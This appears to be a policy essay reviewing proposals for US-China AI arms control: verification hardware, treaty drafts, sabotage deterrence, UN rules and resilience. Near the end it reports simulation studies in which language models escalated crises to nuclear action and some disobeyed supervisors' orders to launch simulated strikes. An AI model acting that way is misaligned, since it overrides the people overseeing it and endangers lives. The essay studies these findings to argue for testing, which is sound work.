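Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on verification technology for international AI agreements, and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops such equipment, and he acknowledges this interest. Even if the true spending were several times higher, it would be tiny compared with the cost of one large data centre. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

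*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay for independent checks but neither choose the checker nor influence the result. Since 1992, American drug companies have similarly paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. But they pay because they can't sell a drug without approval. The treaty that would require checks on AI doesn't exist yet, so no regulator can make AI companies pay for them, and governments would probably have to fund the early research.

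*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated project at one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, perhaps working with similar projects abroad. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to set up a team, and thinks £10 million would be enough to put the country in the lead. Private customers might eventually share the cost, because a business could use the same equipment to check that it is getting the model it paid for. That would give companies a reason to develop monitoring devices even if no treaty followed.

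Baker and colleagues recommend testing devices in pilot projects, then having the best available experts attack them, and only then starting mass production. They suggest using an international competition or intelligence agencies for the attacks. Intelligence agencies have the skills but also a conflict of interest, since an agency that found a flaw might keep it secret. Its government could later use the flaw to cheat as a host or to steal secrets as an inspector. Each government would therefore need its own team to attack every design, rather than rely on the other side's assurance that a device is safe.

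The two sides could still do some of the work together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Milton wants similar experiments for AI in 2027 and proposes holding them in British data centres. China may well see Britain as too close to the United States to be neutral, so its engineers would have to bring their own instruments.

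### Does sharing verification technology help the rival?

AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* favours early joint work on verification but acknowledges that the resulting knowledge has competitive uses. A tamper-resistant chip reassures inspectors and also protects its owner's models from foreign spies. Research on what a chip's power draw reveals can help a thief reconstruct a model. Cheats can use an explanation of how a meter recognises training to work out what to disguise.

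Much of this knowledge is already public, though, including designs for network taps and the results of the power experiments. Secrecy would also offer little protection, because a host government would examine any device before letting it into its buildings. A meter therefore has to work even when the host understands it.

Sharing is riskier when it involves unrepaired flaws or the inner workings of a company's chips. The two sides could avoid most of this risk by agreeing on a common specification and building their own devices, as the Apollo-Soyuz engineers did with their docking gear. American export rules also cover know-how about advanced chips, so the US government might have to license the work. Some of what China learned would serve American interests, since better security would make Chinese models harder for criminals and terrorists to steal.

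### A treaty before it is too late

Scher and colleagues offer their staged path as a concession to politics. They want a treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think such AI could wipe out humanity. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training it would have been illegal under these rules. People could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

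Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to carry out 10^24 operations. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

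A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An inspection and sanctions could follow, and then, as a last resort, "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate for such strikes. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Other members could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence.

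These terms are severe because one country's cheating could defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is hard to imagine nuclear powers applying them to each other. Neither the United States nor China is likely to hand over its chips if it wants to leave a treaty, and an attack on either country's data centres could start a war.

Critics also question the reasoning behind the draft treaty, which builds on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book supports its claims about the danger much more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best remedy and is needed now. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that chips become harder to track as they spread. This is a reasonable case for acting early if one accepts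 their view of the danger. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead.

The treaty would also do little to limit most autonomous weapons. Training software to recognise a tank takes far fewer than 10^22 operations, so an army could keep improving its drones without seeking approval.

### Deterrence by sabotage

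In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) don't expect rivals to agree to a halt. They argue that a country that seeks dominance through AI should expect others to sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep AI from terrorists, they would also track chips, guard the parameters of the best models and have companies block dangerous requests. The third part of their strategy is to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, partly by making advanced chips at home.

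This plan still includes diplomacy and verification. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and allow some view into what happens inside them. A meter showing that a site was doing permitted work could give a nervous rival a reason not to attack it.

Nuclear retaliation is meant to follow an unmistakable attack, but sabotage would depend on a government's guess that a rival's project was about to become dangerous. AI Prospects doubts that governments can know this, or even what their rivals know about them. Its example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years.

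Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a government mistakes a commercial project for a bid for dominance and attacks it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If better monitoring reduced the yearly chance to 1%, the ten-year chance would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the plan needs verification nearly as much as a treaty does. But the threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to hide or bury their data centres, which would make them harder for inspectors and satellites to find.

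### Bargaining from a lead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes American dominance in AI a national goal. It calls for fewer regulations, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American AI to allies. It also recommends exploring location checks on chips, which are a kind of verification, but only to enforce American export controls.

The plan contains no promise to trade any of this lead for an agreement. The idea of bargaining from strength comes more from officials' later statements and actions. In September, Trump accepted a dialogue on AI but refused to slow American development. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American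 lead makes it easier for him to approve talks.

A lead can help in negotiations by giving a country something to trade. In 1979 NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe while offering talks on limiting them, and a 1987 treaty eliminated those missiles and their Soviet counterparts. The Soviet Union could see what it would gain from that bargain, but China has little reason to sign an AI agreement that would keep it in second place. As long as the United States thinks it is winning, it has little reason to offer better terms.

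America's lead may also be disappearing. China Daily, a state newspaper, cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. These scores don't measure America's advantage in chips or the quality of either side's weapons. But if the lead is shrinking, a government that intends to bargain from it has limited time to do so.

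The plan could also be dangerous if it succeeded. AI Prospects warns that a nuclear power that expected to lose the race permanently might take extreme measures first. Supporters of the plan can answer that if talks failed, the United States could rely on its lead for protection but not on a promise from Beijing.

### Rules through the United Nations

China wants governments to write widely accepted rules for military AI under the United Nations. Sun says cooperation between Washington and Beijing should not become a "G2" that decides for everyone else. The two governments could begin by persuading Britain, France and Russia to promise human control of nuclear weapons, take that promise to the UN and later extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and says officials should divide the decision to use nuclear weapons into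 steps and agree on which ones software must not take.

A UN process could start without new technology, but any limits would eventually need inspectors that all members trust. Cheating would be hard to punish because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American government's Sandia National Laboratories, lists the UN's role among the main disagreements between the two countries. Trump's attack in Shenzhen on "globalist regulation" suggests that they still disagree about it.

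Supporters of the UN can reply that rules agreed between two countries would not bind the many others that buy drones or rent out chips. But Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, is not a UN member, and Beijing would oppose giving it a seat. A UN treaty on chips would therefore need a separate arrangement with Taiwan, where inspectors could count the chips most easily.

### Resilience before restraint

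Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments agree, so they want more work on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call it the most neglected defence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on technical progress, which leaves time to reform institutions. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of this outlook, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

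ARIA, a British state research agency, had planned to develop a method that other countries might adopt for checking AI systems before use. It now thinks timely international agreement on such a method is less likely and is putting more effort into resilience.

Governments can harden their power grids and hospitals without getting a rival's permission or inspecting its facilities. But they may spend too little on these defences because everyone shares the benefits while a few organisations bear the costs, as Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, partly answers this problem by treating resilience as part of a country's competitive strength, which might persuade a government that cares mainly about winning.

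Scher and colleagues object that defence will sometimes be too expensive or too late, for instance against biological weapons. Resilience also does not stop two autonomous warships from firing at each other by mistake.

It could, however, make arms control easier. In the invented example of the transparency-security trade-off, restraint was worth 10, but inspectors needed a 40% chance of detection, and inspection that strong exposed secrets worth 16, which ruled out a deal. Now suppose better defences halve the gain from undetected cheating from 30 to 15, while a cheat who is caught still loses 20. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating is worth

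15(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 15 − 35*p*

This is no more than 10 once *p* reaches about 14%. If the harm from inspection is proportional to the inspection's strength, that harm falls to about 6, and restraint still leaves each side with a benefit of about 4. Better defences would make a deal possible with the same intrusive equipment. This works only for attacks that defences can blunt, and only if the rival doesn't see the defences as preparation for attacking it, a fear the superpowers had about missile defences.

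### Can verification research keep pace?

ARIA says the most advanced AI has progressed faster than ARIA expected when its programme began. Verification research has so few engineers that more money could speed it up considerably, and AI can help them. AI Prospects predicts that AI will fairly soon produce provably secure software, which would make monitoring devices easier to trust. But the same tools will help cheats find weaknesses, and software cannot much shorten the years needed to replace millions of chips.

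Researchers can partly protect their methods from becoming outdated by basing them on things that change slowly. Counting chips and fingerprinting network traffic don't depend much on how a model works, but a test for a particular dangerous ability, or a meter that detects today's training methods, may need replacing every year. An agreement could leave these updates to a technical body, as Scher and colleagues propose, so that governments wouldn't have to renegotiate the treaty each time.

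### What researchers can do

The body would need people who understand both AI and arms control, and few people do. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, called on AI researchers to help fill this gap. They argue that diplomats can't write rules for abilities that nobody has defined or can measure. The INF Treaty's sensor could identify a banned missile, but no instrument can yet show whether an AI model will behave dangerously.

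Fujimoto and Benz also worry that a government might be unable to guarantee its own compliance. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study, some newer models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These simulations are weak evidence of how an armed force would use a model, but they are a good reason to test military systems before relying on them in a crisis.

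One proposal is to study whether computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally. If it does, governments could limit military computing alone and spare the civilian economy. This would be an attractive compromise, but inspectors would have to tell military from civilian computing, and no method now under development does this reliably.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that openness can expose a country's weaknesses and that it may be too early for AI arms control, but they argue that the political obstacles make the risks more urgent. That urgency is a good reason to do the research, though it doesn't reduce the obstacles.

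Camp and Bachman want researchers to meet across borders, as scientists from both sides of the Cold War did at the Pugwash Conferences to discuss nuclear weapons. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track 2. One such dialogue, between Tsinghua and Brookings, had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Camp and Bachman would add more engineers to these talks and have the national laboratories help run them, since engineers can tell negotiators which promises can be checked.

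Unofficial talks let experts try out ideas that no government has to defend, but they can't commit anyone. Chan considers official talks essential because Chinese participants need approval from the top. Many of the best AI researchers work for companies that compete with each other and sell to armed forces, so their employers may not want them to talk to foreign colleagues about how data centres work. Governments could make these conversations easier by agreeing on a list of subjects that researchers may discuss without risking their jobs or an espionage charge.
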